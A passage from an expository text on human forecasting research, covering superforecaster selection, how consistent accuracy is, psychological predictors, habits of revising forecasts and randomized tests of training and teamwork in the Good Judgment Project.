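Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, avoided the problem of teams by studying only people who forecast alone. Using four years of data from the same project, they split each person's questions at random into two halves and compared accuracy between them. Across 50 such splits, the typical correlation among 515 forecasters was 0.75.

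Both halves came from the same period, although the researchers' term for this, test-retest reliability, suggests a comparison between one year and the next. A forecaster who was attentive in 2012 and bored by 2014 would have both attentive and bored forecasts in each half. The figure therefore shows that accuracy carried over to other questions, but not that it lasted over time.

Correlations over time are lower. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that forecasters' leaderboard ranks correlated 0.37 between the project's second and third seasons and 0.44 between the third and fourth. In its prediction markets, where people traded on outcomes and were ranked by profit, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.18. Even so, *Crowd Prediction Systems* finds markets and direct probability forecasts equally good at identifying elite forecasters. Small crowds of elite forecasters are also more accurate than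 larger, less select ones.

Tetlock's experts had been about as consistent. Their calibration on short-range questions correlated 0.53 with their calibration on long-range ones, and the correlation for discrimination was 0.44. The correlations between questions inside and outside their specialism were 0.39 for calibration and 0.31 for discrimination.

With a correlation of 0.4 between seasons, a forecaster who finishes one standard deviation above average in one season should, on average, finish 0.4 standard deviations above it in the next. If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two randomly chosen forecasters in one season has about a 63% chance of beating the other again in the next, so past scores are some help in choosing whom to consult.

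### Choosing the superforecasters

The Good Judgment Project tested whether its top forecasters would stay accurate. After the first season, it chose the five best forecasters from each of its 12 experimental conditions, 60 people in all, or roughly the top 2%. Choosing from every condition meant that the group didn't come only from the most helpful one. The project called them superforecasters and put them in five teams of 12 for the second season.

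A 2014 paper by Mellers and colleagues compares these forecasters' scores with those of other forecasters at different stages of a question. The figures below cover second-year questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Group (Brier score, 0 to 2) | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Ordinary teams with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
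| Individuals without training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

The superforecasters' first-week score was slightly better than the 0.26 that untrained individuals scored in the last week, when much more was known. Mellers and colleagues found that the superforecasters were better calibrated than trained members of ordinary teams, and that much of their advantage came from discrimination. They also worked harder, answering an average of 95 questions each, compared with 61 for members of ordinary teams.

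Superforecasters kept their lead beyond one season. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) reports standardized scores, where higher is better, for people who regularly explained their forecasts. Superforecasters averaged 0.45, 0.38 and 0.39 in the second, third and fourth years, while trained members of ordinary teams averaged 0.17, 0.13 and 0.21. The project added new top performers to the superforecaster group each season, so these averages do not follow the original 60.

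Mellers and colleagues reported no sign that forecasters who finished in the top 2% fell back in the second year. This is surprising, because anyone who finishes that high has probably had some good luck as well as skill, and the luck should not repeat. The top 2% of a bell curve average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. If one season's results correlate about 0.4 with the next, then by a rough calculation the group should drop to about one standard deviation above the mean.

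Selection alone therefore probably does not explain the superforecasters' results. Something also seems to have made them better, possibly their flattering title, their strong teammates or a reason to put in more effort. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, members of the elite teams were more likely than other forecasters to share relevant news and question their teammates. Mellers and colleagues compared the effect of grouping these forecasters together to a "steroid injection".

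The tournament can't show how much selection and environment each contributed, because the project left no equally able group outside the elite teams. Separating the two would have required identifying, say, 120 top forecasters and randomly choosing half of them to carry on as before. Karvetski and colleagues estimated that superforecaster status added 0.23 standard deviations to the usual benefits of training and teamwork, but that figure combines natural ability with the effects of an elite team. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

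### What the tests predicted

Researchers used the project's entrance tests to study what accurate forecasters had in common. In a short form of Raven's matrices, people completed visual patterns. The cognitive reflection test consisted of questions whose obvious answer is wrong. True-or-false questions tested political knowledge, such as whether Azerbaijan and Armenia had formally settled their border dispute. Questionnaires measured actively open-minded thinking, which means looking for and weighing evidence against one's own view, and need for closure, which is a desire for quick and definite answers.

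The table gives each measure's correlation with forecasting error in the 743-person sample. A negative number means that people who scored higher on the test tended to make smaller errors. The last column gives the chance that a test would pick the more accurate of two randomly chosen forecasters, again assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

| Measure | Correlation with error | Chance of picking the better forecaster |
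|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices | −0.23 | 57% |
| Political knowledge, second-year test | −0.20 | 56% |
| Political knowledge, first-year test | −0.18 | 56% |
| Cognitive reflection | −0.15 | 55% |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.10 | 53% |
| Numeracy | −0.09 | 53% |
| Hedgehog rather than fox | 0.09 | 53% |
| Need for closure | 0.03 | 51% |

(The running text of Mellers and colleagues at one point gives 0.59 as the correlation between political knowledge and accuracy. That is actually the correlation between the two knowledge tests.)

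None of these measures is much better than a coin toss for picking the more accurate of two people. Combining intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness raised the correlation with accuracy to 0.31, which accounts for about 10% of the variation in accuracy between forecasters. Adding training, teamwork, time spent on each question and frequency of updating to the model raised the correlation to 0.64. Frequency of updating was the strongest single correlate. Mellers and colleagues note that the 0.64 figure would be lower for people whose data were not used to fit the model.

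The small correlations in this sample may understate how much intelligence and knowledge matter in general, because these forecasters were unusually able and a test cannot separate people who all do well on it. They averaged 8.56 out of 12 on Raven's matrices, compared with 7.07 for a sample of first-year students at the University of Toronto. On the three-question reflection test they averaged 2.10, close to the 2.18 of students at MIT. Between 86% and 93% of them answered each numeracy question correctly. All these correlations might well be larger in a sample of the general public, but the tournament data can't show by how much.

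Measurement error also lowers these correlations, but not by much. Correcting for the imperfect reliability of Raven's matrices and the accuracy scores would raise the correlation between them from 0.23 to about 0.29. The same correction would raise open-mindedness's correlation with accuracy from 0.10 to about 0.13.

Intelligence seems to have mattered less as the tournament went on. The correlation between scores on Raven's matrices, an intelligence test, and forecasting error was −0.22 over the first 50 questions and −0.10 over the last 50. Mellers and colleagues suggest that practice had begun to narrow the differences between forecasters. But the comparison was not an experiment, and changes in the questions or in people's effort over the two years could also explain the decline.

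The evidence that political knowledge predicts accuracy is also weaker than the table suggests. Among people who worked alone, Atanasov and colleagues analysed fluid intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness together with updating habits, and intelligence was the only one of the three traits that still predicted accuracy. Knowledge could still help indirectly, for instance if well-informed people follow the news and revise their forecasts more.

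### Foxes and hedgehogs again

These results make the fox and hedgehog labels less useful in practice. Reasoning style had been the clearest correlate of accuracy among Tetlock's experts. In the tournament, people who described themselves as more like hedgehogs made slightly larger errors, but Mellers and colleagues did not count the correlation of 0.09 as significant. They did count the correlation of 0.10 for open-mindedness as significant, but the two are so close in size that this difference should not carry much weight. Both correlations are in the direction Tetlock's theory predicts but are too weak to identify good forecasters.

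The tournament differed from the earlier study in important ways. It attracted people willing to have their predictions scored for months, and few of them can have been dogmatic. Their average open-mindedness score was 5.91 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the lowest was 4. People who stubbornly believe in one big idea may do much worse, but the tournament included hardly any of them for comparison. Receiving regular scores may also have discouraged hedgehogs from relying on one big idea.

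The measure is another problem. Mellers and colleagues describe it as a single question about whether forecasters see themselves as foxes or hedgehogs, on a scale from 1 to 5. Yet their reported scores run from 1.9 to 6, which that question could not produce. Atanasov and Himmelstein mention that the project also used a ten-item scale, which may have produced those scores. Both measures rely on people to describe their own thinking, which they may not do well.

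### What forecasters wrote

A way around this is to look at how people argued for their forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues used software to analyse the first explanation each person gave on each question. They looked for comparison classes, meaning similar past cases that could supply a base rate. In a 2019 IARPA tournament, for example, forecasters had to predict whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile that summer. One forecaster speculated about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind had been in 2017, which is a first step towards a base rate.

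They also measured two kinds of complexity. Dialectical complexity means weighing competing views, as in writing with many "howevers". Elaborative complexity means adding reasons for the same conclusion, as in writing with many "moreovers". The analysis covered 485 people in the 2019 tournament and Good Judgment Project forecasters from all four years. IARPA recruited the 2019 group through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. People in that group could see one another's forecasts but didn't work in teams. Positive correlations in this table mean greater accuracy.

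| Feature of the explanation | 2019 tournament | Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Elaborative complexity | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Number of words | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Tentative words ("maybe", "perhaps") | 0.17 | 0.03 |

Longer explanations contain more of nearly everything, so length is the natural baseline. Use of comparison classes and dialectical complexity predicted accuracy significantly better than length did in both groups, but elaborative complexity did not in the 2019 tournament. This gives some support to the idea that foxes, who take opposing considerations seriously, forecast more accurately, even though people's descriptions of themselves were a poor guide to their accuracy.

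Tentative wording is a less reliable sign of accuracy. People who used more of it were more accurate in the first group but not in the second, and training improved accuracy but made people use fewer tentative words. A writer who often says "perhaps" may be weighing the evidence or just avoiding commitment.

Forecasters' written explanations were also a better guide to their accuracy than their own reports of how they had reasoned. In the fourth year of the Good Judgment Project, forecasters ticked a box if they had considered a comparison class. Their answers correlated 0.15 with accuracy, while the software's assessment of their text correlated 0.33, even though the software's scores correlated only 0.52 with human ratings.

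The larger correlations in the Good Judgment Project could partly reflect which condition people were in, because the sample mixed individuals, teams and superforecasters, some of whom had been trained to use comparison classes. Not all of the project's forecasters wrote explanations, either. In the first year, only 14 of the roughly 200 untrained individuals wrote enough to qualify. The 2019 figures don't mix conditions, so they are probably a better estimate of how well the habit of looking for comparison classes predicts an individual forecaster's accuracy.

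One piece of writing is much weaker evidence than an average over many. Given one explanation from a superforecaster and one from a trained member of an ordinary team, the best model would have identified the superforecaster's about 64% of the time. Even that figure is inflated, because the researchers tested the model on the same explanations they had used to build it. They also suggest trying the method on media commentary, but writers there often want to persuade as well as predict, and the same features might mean something else.

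### Finding good forecasters sooner

The Good Judgment Project found its superforecasters by giving thousands of volunteers about a hundred questions in a season. In *Superforecasting reality check*, Katsagounos, Thomakos and colleagues (2020) asked whether a smaller organisation could do the same. They recruited 314 people from one European country, mainly from universities and the public sector, and gave them 14 geopolitical questions over nine months. Of the recruits, 195 answered enough questions to be included in the analysis.

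People became candidates by finishing in the top 2% on at least five of the first six questions, and were confirmed if they did the same on at least six of the last eight. Three people became candidates, and two of them were confirmed. With a looser standard of the top 25%, 38 people qualified, out of a possible 49.

Katsagounos and colleagues take this as evidence that superforecasters exist, because anyone would be extremely unlikely to pass by luck. But their calculation wrongly treats a forecaster's results on different questions as independent. Someone who always says 0% gets a perfect score whenever the event doesn't happen, so a habit of making extreme forecasts can produce a run of top rankings without any insight into the events. The two successful forecasters may have been excellent, but 14 questions are too few to distinguish skill from a lucky habit. The researchers' more useful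 suggestion is that a small organisation can look for its best forecasters, whether or not any of them is a superforecaster.

Psychological tests can help identify accurate forecasters while their track records are short. IARPA's second tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, began in 2017 and randomly assigned forecasters to three research groups so that no group could gain an advantage by recruiting better people. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) used the tournament's two seasons to compare how well psychological tests and past results predicted accuracy at different points in time. Intelligence consistently predicted accuracy, but past performance became a stronger predictor than the tests as more questions were settled.

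Their estimates of skill worked better when they allowed for how long before the outcome each forecast was made, because late forecasts are easier. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein, past and later accuracy in this work had correlations of 0.30 to 0.54, on data not used to estimate the forecasters' skill. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023), in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, also describe past accuracy as the best predictor of future accuracy, but note that good forecasts still require reasoning ability and knowledge of the subject. An organisation with no records could start by testing people's reasoning, then rely more on their forecasting scores as the first few dozen questions are resolved.

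## How accurate forecasters revise their estimates

A track record takes months to build, but an organisation can watch how people revise their forecasts from the start. In the Good Judgment Project, forecasters who revised often were more accurate than those who rarely did, and those who made small changes were more accurate than those who made large ones. Frequent revision kept forecasts up to date. Small revisions were mainly a sign that the first estimate had been good, so "make small revisions" is poor advice for someone whose first estimate was bad.

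### Measuring revisions

Atanasov and colleagues give the example of a forecaster estimating the probability that Bashar al-Assad would cease to be president of Syria by 1 May 2020. She enters 25% twice, then 45%, then 9%. Her frequency is three, because she gave three different estimates, including the first. Her average step is 28 percentage points, the mean of a 20-point change and a 36-point change. One of her four entries repeated her previous estimate, a rate of 25%.

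The researchers calculated these measures for their 515 solo forecasters, all of whom had revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. The data covered 481 questions, which typically stayed open for 81 days. On average, forecasters made an original estimate and one revision per question, and moved by 20 points when they revised. Restatements made up 19% of their entries.

A surprising event can lead people to revise sharply and also worsen their scores, which would make large revisions look bad even if they were sensible. To avoid this, the researchers measured each person's revision habits on one random half of their questions and accuracy on the other half, using the same splits as in their test of consistency.

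People's revision habits were even more consistent between the two halves of the questions than their accuracy was, with correlations of 0.98 for frequency, 0.83 for restating and 0.79 for step size. People who took larger steps on one half made larger errors on the other, with a correlation of 0.45. People who revised more often made smaller errors, with a correlation of −0.32. Restating had almost no correlation with error at first, because people who restated often also revised often. After the researchers controlled for frequency, restating predicted slightly worse accuracy.

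The researchers also used their model to convert these differences into Brier scores on the 0 to 2 scale. An untrained forecaster with average habits would score 0.36. An otherwise identical forecaster who changed an estimate by 10 points at a time instead of 20 would score 0.33, as would one who gave 2.8 estimates per question instead of 1.7.

### Small steps and good first estimates

Atanasov and colleagues then divided the forecasters into four groups, according to whether they were above or below the median for frequency (1.6 estimates per question) and step size (19 points).

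| Revision habit | People | Brier score (0 to 2) | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 164 | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |
| Large and frequent | 93 | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small and infrequent | 94 | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large and infrequent | 164 | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |

The best and worst groups differed by 0.140, of which 0.119 came from discrimination and the rest from calibration.

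Frequent updating and small steps were linked to accuracy at different times. Forecasters who updated one standard deviation more often than average were no better than others on their first forecasts, but were better by 0.18 on the standardized Brier score on their last. Forecasters whose steps were one standard deviation smaller than average were better by 0.12 on their first forecasts and by only 0.04 on their last. The link between small steps and accurate first forecasts makes sense, because someone who starts near the right answer has less to correct. If an event is not going to happen, a forecaster who starts at 15% has to come down by 15 points, while one who starts at 60% has to come down by 60.

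In Scientific American's *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes*, Atanasov distinguishes forecasters who revise their estimates often from those who revise them in small steps. The second group was not especially hardworking or knowledgeable, but did well on tests of reasoning and made unusually accurate first estimates. The best forecasters combined the strengths of both groups.

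Revision habits help identify accurate forecasters early, but past accuracy is a better guide once it is available. The three habits and whether a person had received training together accounted for 28% of the variation in accuracy between forecasters. Adding each person's accuracy on the other half of the questions raised this to 57%.

### Why small steps are not a recipe

To test whether large revisions themselves made forecasters less accurate, Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with smaller or larger revisions and scored the last forecast on each question. With revisions 30% smaller, the forecaster in the Syria example would have gone from 25% to 39% and then to about 14%. With revisions 30% larger, she would have gone from 25% to 51% and then to about 4%. Assad was still president on the deadline, so her actual last forecast of 9% scores 0.016 on the 0 to 2 scale.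 The smaller revisions would have given her 0.038 and the larger ones 0.004.

Across all forecasters, making revisions smaller worsened scores by up to 4%, while making them 20% to 30% larger improved scores by only 0.3%. Even people who already made small revisions would have improved by 0.7% with larger ones. But the final forecasts of people who made small revisions scored 0.22 on average, about a quarter lower (better) than the 0.29 of people who made large ones. An organisation would therefore gain far more by choosing people who make small revisions than by telling its existing staff to change the size of theirs.

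Small changes to someone else's forecast can even be harmful. Atanasov and colleagues cite work by Fildes, Goodwin and others on supply-chain planning, where experts adjusted the output of statistical models. Small adjustments made the forecasts worse, while large ones improved them. One possible reason is that people knew how much to trust their own earlier estimates but not a model's. Some experts may also have made small changes to look attentive.

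The Good Judgment Project assigned training at random, so its results give some evidence about cause and effect. Trained forecasters revised their estimates by 19 points on average, compared with 22 for untrained ones. These smaller revisions statistically accounted for 29% of training's effect on accuracy (95% confidence interval: 9% to 55%). More frequent revision accounted for another 17%, but the confidence interval for that figure included zero.

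The 29% figure doesn't mean that smaller steps caused that much of the improvement. The project randomly assigned the training but not the step sizes, and the course never told people to make small revisions. The course's advice to start from base rates may have improved their first estimates and left them with less to correct later. In that case, better starting points would explain both the smaller steps and the better scores.

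### What a rational revision looks like

A forecaster's estimate today should already account for the news that might arrive tomorrow. It should therefore equal the average of the estimates they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. A forecaster at 60% who expects, on average, to be at 70% next week should move to 70% now.

This rule applies only to the average change, so a rise can still be much more likely than a fall. Suppose a forecaster gives the leading candidate in an election an 80% chance of winning. The next poll has a three in four chance of raising that estimate to 82% and a one in four chance of lowering it to 74%. The expected change is zero, even though the forecaster will probably revise upwards.

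The rule also implies that no news could lower an estimate of 100%. In their 2014 paper, Mellers and colleagues found that forecasts of 100% made during the first fifth of a question's life were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. The early forecasts were already overconfident when people made them, and the failure to update, which Mellers and colleagues blame, kept them in place for longer.

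Predictable drift is especially common on questions with a deadline. Take a question like the one about a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea, with a 20% chance of a clash within four months and the same risk in each month. The monthly risk is then about 5.4%. After one quiet month, the right estimate is 15.4%, after two it is 10.6%, and after three it is 5.4%. A forecaster who starts at 20% can be almost 95% sure of lowering the estimate after a month. But 20% is still the right starting point, because there is a small chance that the estimate will jump to 100%:

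0.946 × 15.4% + 0.054 × 100% = 20%.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, give a similar example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. Each day without a gaffe slightly raises his chance of winning, and a single gaffe reduces it to zero. A forecaster who raised the estimate slightly after each such day would be right at every stage, though an observer who saw only the slow rise might think the forecaster was updating too slowly.

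Steady drift on one question is therefore weak evidence of a mistake. Someone who reacts too slowly should show a pattern across many questions, such as events they call 80% likely happening 90% of the time. Good forecasting practice can also produce a worse score on a particular question. When the killing settled the actual China Sea question, the trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

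Deadlines may also explain part of the link between small steps and accuracy. Timing mattered on 92% of the questions Atanasov and colleagues studied, and on 73% of all the questions, timing mattered and the status quo held. On that 73%, a forecaster who lowered the estimated chance of change a little every week would have made small, frequent revisions in the right direction. Small steps clearly predicted accuracy on these questions. On the rest, the link was about a third as strong and not statistically significant, but only 165 people had answered enough of them to be included. Revision frequency predicted accuracy about equally well on both sets.

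Atanasov and colleagues argue that their results would hold even if more questions had ended in change. Their data support this better for how often forecasters update than for how much they change their estimates each time. They also warn that the findings may not apply where single pieces of news matter a great deal, as in professional sport or clinical drug trials. Anyone should revise an estimate by a large amount after a last-minute goal or a failed trial.

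### A test for too much movement

Nobody knows the right probability of a political event on a given day, so it is hard to tell whether a forecaster has overreacted to the news. Augenblick and Rabin devised a test for this that doesn't require knowing what the news was. A rational forecaster whose estimates move a lot should, on average, also move closer to certainty. Someone who keeps swinging between 30% and 70% without becoming more certain is probably reacting to noise.

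Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the estimate. Uncertainty is the probability multiplied by one minus the probability, the same formula as in the breakdown of the Brier score. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Uncertainty is zero once the outcome is known, so expected movement over the whole question equals the uncertainty at the start.

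Their example is the chance of getting two heads from two tosses of a fair coin. It starts at 25%, so initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, the chance falls to zero and stays there, and movement is 0.25² = 0.0625. If the first toss is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a movement of 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, the same as the initial uncertainty.

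The forecasts in the Syria example also started at 25%. They moved to 45%, to 9% and, once the deadline had passed, to zero, for a total movement of 0.178. This is very close to the expected 0.1875, even though the jump to 45% and drop to 9% look erratic. A single question rarely shows whether someone revises rationally, because a rational forecaster will sometimes move much more or much less than expected. The exceptions are extreme cases, such as someone who starts at 50% and then swings between 30% and 70% thirteen times. A rational forecaster would have less than a 5% chance of moving that much.

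Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to Good Judgment Project data from 3,408 forecasters and 291 events. On average, estimates moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and 64% of forecasters moved their estimates too much. Random reporting errors could produce this result only if they were implausibly large, with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for an estimate of 50%. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, those with more excess movement in the first half of the year also tended to have more in the second half, with a correlation of 0.71.

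An excess of 20% is modest compared with the excess found in people's wage expectations. In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) applied the same test to a national survey of these expectations and found movement more than five times as large as the fall in uncertainty. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came much closer to the rational standard, moving 4.6% too much during sports matches, or 1.2% once Augenblick and Rabin left out very small trades.

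These results seem to conflict with the simulation, in which slightly larger steps would have improved the final forecasts, and with Tetlock's earlier finding that experts, especially hedgehogs, revised too little after surprises. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) offers one possible explanation. It found, in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. A forecaster with this habit could overreact to minor headlines for weeks and then revise too little after a decisive event. The simulation also scored only the final forecasts, not unnecessary swings along the way.

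The test can identify people who revise erratically, but passing it doesn't prove skill. Someone who makes a well-calibrated first estimate and never revisits the question will pass on average, because their estimate changes only when the outcome is known.

### Does frequent revision cause accuracy?

In the 743-person study, Mellers and colleagues found that people who made more forecasts per question tended to have lower forecasting error (a correlation of −0.49). If scores follow a bell curve, the more frequent reviser of two people would be the more accurate one about 66% of the time, compared with 57% for the person who scored better on the best of the psychological tests. In their first season in elite teams, superforecasters made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, while members of ordinary teams made 1.6 and people working alone made 1.4.

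Neither Mellers and colleagues nor Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned people to revise more or less often, so these figures don't prove that revising causes accuracy. The best evidence that it does comes from comparing first and last forecasts. Atanasov and colleagues found that frequent revisers' first forecasts were no better than other people's, which suggests that frequent revisers weren't simply more talented. In the model used by Mellers and colleagues, the link between revision frequency and accuracy also disappeared for first forecasts and grew stronger for last ones. This pattern is what one would expect if people improved their forecasts by responding to news.

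But frequent revisers also logged in more often, attempted more questions and clicked on more news links. They knew more about politics and scored higher on open-mindedness, though not on fluid intelligence. Mellers and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable and intelligent people may have enjoyed the task more and so worked harder at it, or that working at it may have made people more knowledgeable. In either case, frequent revision is partly a sign of interest, so requiring uninterested people to revise every week might improve their accuracy very little.

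Effort alone does not fully explain accuracy either. The number of questions people attempted was almost uncorrelated with accuracy. Restating an old forecast also takes some effort, but it was associated with slightly worse scores. More time spent deliberating, however, was associated with smaller errors (a correlation of −0.30). Effort probably helps when people use it to find and weigh new information, which leads them to revise their forecasts. Training and teamwork still predicted better scores after Mellers and colleagues adjusted for how often people revised and when they first forecast, so revision wasn't the only source of accuracy.

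Revising more often probably helps less when people already revise often. Atanasov and colleagues also studied 175 superforecasters, who averaged 5.1 forecasts per question and changed their estimates by 11 points at a time. Within this group, smaller changes predicted accuracy as strongly as among ordinary forecasters. The link between frequent revision and accuracy was about a third weaker and no longer statistically significant, partly because the group was small. The case for revising more often is therefore strongest for people who rarely update their first forecast, as was true of many of the volunteers.

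## Randomized tests of training and teamwork

Forecasters choose their own revision habits, so comparing those habits can't establish what makes people accurate. The Good Judgment Project also randomly assigned volunteers to take a short course or not, and to work alone or in a team. Both the course and teamwork improved accuracy, and teamwork usually helped more. Among people working alone, the course lowered Brier scores by 6% to 12%. Other researchers have since tested similar training on military officers and intelligence analysts. Their results suggest that much of the benefit comes from making people less confident, which helps only those who were overconfident.

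### What each group learned and saw

In the first season, Mellers and colleagues combined three kinds of training with four ways of working. They reported the results of one of these ways of working, a prediction market, elsewhere. The other three, each combined with the three kinds of training, made nine groups averaging 177 people each.

Some forecasters had no training. The rest took one of two online modules, each lasting about 45 minutes, with questions to check their understanding. The probability module taught forecasters to look for comparison classes, average estimates from polls, models and expert panels, and extend past trends when predicting a quantity such as a price. It also warned them about overconfidence, neglect of base rates and confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes).

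The scenario module was closer to the training intelligence agencies already gave their analysts. It taught people to imagine more possible futures, map them with decision trees and question their assumptions. It also taught them to avoid predicting too much change and to avoid giving competing outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%, a mistake Tetlock's foxes had made in his scenario exercises.

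Independent forecasters worked alone and saw nobody else's estimates. Crowd-informed forecasters also worked alone, but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts. Members of teams of up to 25 could use a website to share news, forecasts and reasons and to criticise one another's arguments, though the site did not systematically display every member's forecast. They also had an extra lesson on explaining forecasts and giving constructive criticism, so the team results combine the effects of the lesson and the discussion.

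The second season kept the probability module but dropped the scenario module and the crowd-informed groups. Teams had at most 15 members. The project randomly reassigned people who had taken the scenario module to probability training or to no training. Some of the "untrained" forecasters had therefore taken the scenario module the year before, which probably made training look slightly less effective than it was.

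### Scores with and without training and teams

The table covers questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Group (Brier score, 0 to 2) | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Year 1** | | | |
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, scenario training | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Crowd-informed, no training | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
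| Crowd-informed, scenario training | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Crowd-informed, probability training | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Team, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Team, scenario training | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| **Year 2** | | | |
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
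| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

In the middle weeks of Year 1, probability training improved the score of people working alone from 0.40 to 0.36. Joining a team without training improved it to 0.33, and people who had both training and a team scored 0.30. The combined improvement of 0.10 was nearly the sum of the separate improvements, 0.04 and 0.07.

In Year 2, training made team members' scores slightly worse in the first week, better by 0.04 in the middle weeks, and no different in the last week. Team members may have learned much of what the course taught from one another, although the experiment didn't test this. Untrained people working alone were much less accurate than everyone else.

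Seeing the crowd's estimates helped untrained people little. Untrained crowd-informed forecasters scored only 0.01 or 0.02 better than untrained people who didn't see the estimates, while untrained teams scored 0.09 better in the last week. Among people with probability training, seeing the estimates improved last-week scores from 0.29 to 0.23. Their course had taught them to average several estimates, which may have helped them use the crowd's.

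These raw scores don't adjust for which questions people chose to answer. When Mellers and colleagues standardized the scores within each question, teams still beat crowd-informed forecasters, who beat independent ones, and probability training beat scenario training. Within teams, people who posted more comments were also more accurate. The correlation between number of comments and error was −0.19 in the first year and −0.22 in the second. Nobody assigned people to comment, so those who commented more may have been more interested or knowledgeable to begin with.

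The evidence for teamwork is somewhat weaker than it looks from the number of forecasters, because each person is counted separately in the statistical tests even though teammates influence one another. The 500 or so team forecasters in Year 1 may have formed only about 20 teams, so one or two unusually good teams could have noticeably affected the average. The similar result in Year 2 makes luck a less likely explanation, though many of the same people took part in both years.

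### Four years of training

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) followed the training through all four seasons of the tournament. The course changed from year to year but never took more than an hour. By the third season it was called CHAMPS KNOW, an acronym for ten pieces of advice. The CHAMPS part covered comparison classes, searching for information, adjusting forecasts, mathematical models, post-mortems on past forecasts and selecting which questions to answer. The KNOW part was about politics: the main players, the norms of institutions, other perspectives and "wildcards" such as accidents.

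Chang and colleagues illustrate the use of a comparison class with the US claim in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. At the time of the invasion, seven countries acknowledged having nuclear weapons and observers suspected an eighth, or about 4% of 194 countries. Including chemical and biological weapons raises the figure to 13%, and counting only the Middle East raises it to 17%. Evidence specific to Iraq could reasonably have led an analyst to an estimate well above 17%, but Chang and colleagues found no record that US analysts had considered any such base rate.

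The gains below are for people working alone.

| Season | No training (Brier score, 0 to 2) | Probability training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| Year 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| Year 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| Year 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

Scenario training did about as well as probability training in Year 1, with an improvement of 11%. The earlier finding was that probability training was better, but Chang and colleagues counted only people who had worked alone and answered more than 30 questions, which may explain the difference. The 30-question cut-off also weakens the randomization. It left 152 untrained forecasters in Year 1 but only 119 with probability training and 113 with scenario training, so training may have affected who stayed in the sample as well as how well they forecast. The 2014 analysis had no such cut-off and still found a clear benefit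 from training.

The gain was smaller in the two seasons after the project added the political advice. There is no sign that the advice helped, but the smaller gain doesn't prove it was useless, because the questions and many of the forecasters had also changed by then.

In the fourth season, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which advice they had used, and they did so for 69% of their 6,714 explanations. About two-thirds of those cited "Hunt for the right information", and only one in eight cited comparison classes. Yet forecasts citing comparison classes were the most accurate, with an average score of 0.17, compared with 0.37 when trained forecasters ticked nothing and 0.49 in the untrained group. Trained forecasters also scored better when they cited mathematical models or selecting questions than when they ticked nothing. The political advice, taken together, did not predict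 accuracy.

Comparison classes may have scored well partly because past cases are easiest to find for regular events, which are often easier to predict anyway. Post-mortems had the worst average score, 1.04, probably because people carry them out after a forecast has gone wrong. The project didn't assign different lessons to different people, which researchers would have to do to find out which advice works.

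A season's experience alone, by contrast, had no visible benefit. In Year 2, untrained people who had taken part the year before scored 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers. In Year 3, returning forecasters did worse than newcomers, at 0.36 against 0.33. Chang and colleagues report that both trained and untrained people improved during each season, which they credit to practice, but scores also improve as questions approach their deadlines.

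The researchers found more support for what they call targeted practice, or making more forecasts on each question. In Year 1, trained people made 1.58 forecasts per question and untrained people 1.35. This difference statistically accounted for about a sixth of the benefit of training, leaving most of it unexplained. In their discussion, they say the pattern held in three of the four years, but their results show it clearly only in the first and third. After the first year, training helped people with high and low scores on reasoning tests about equally.

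### Bias, information and noise

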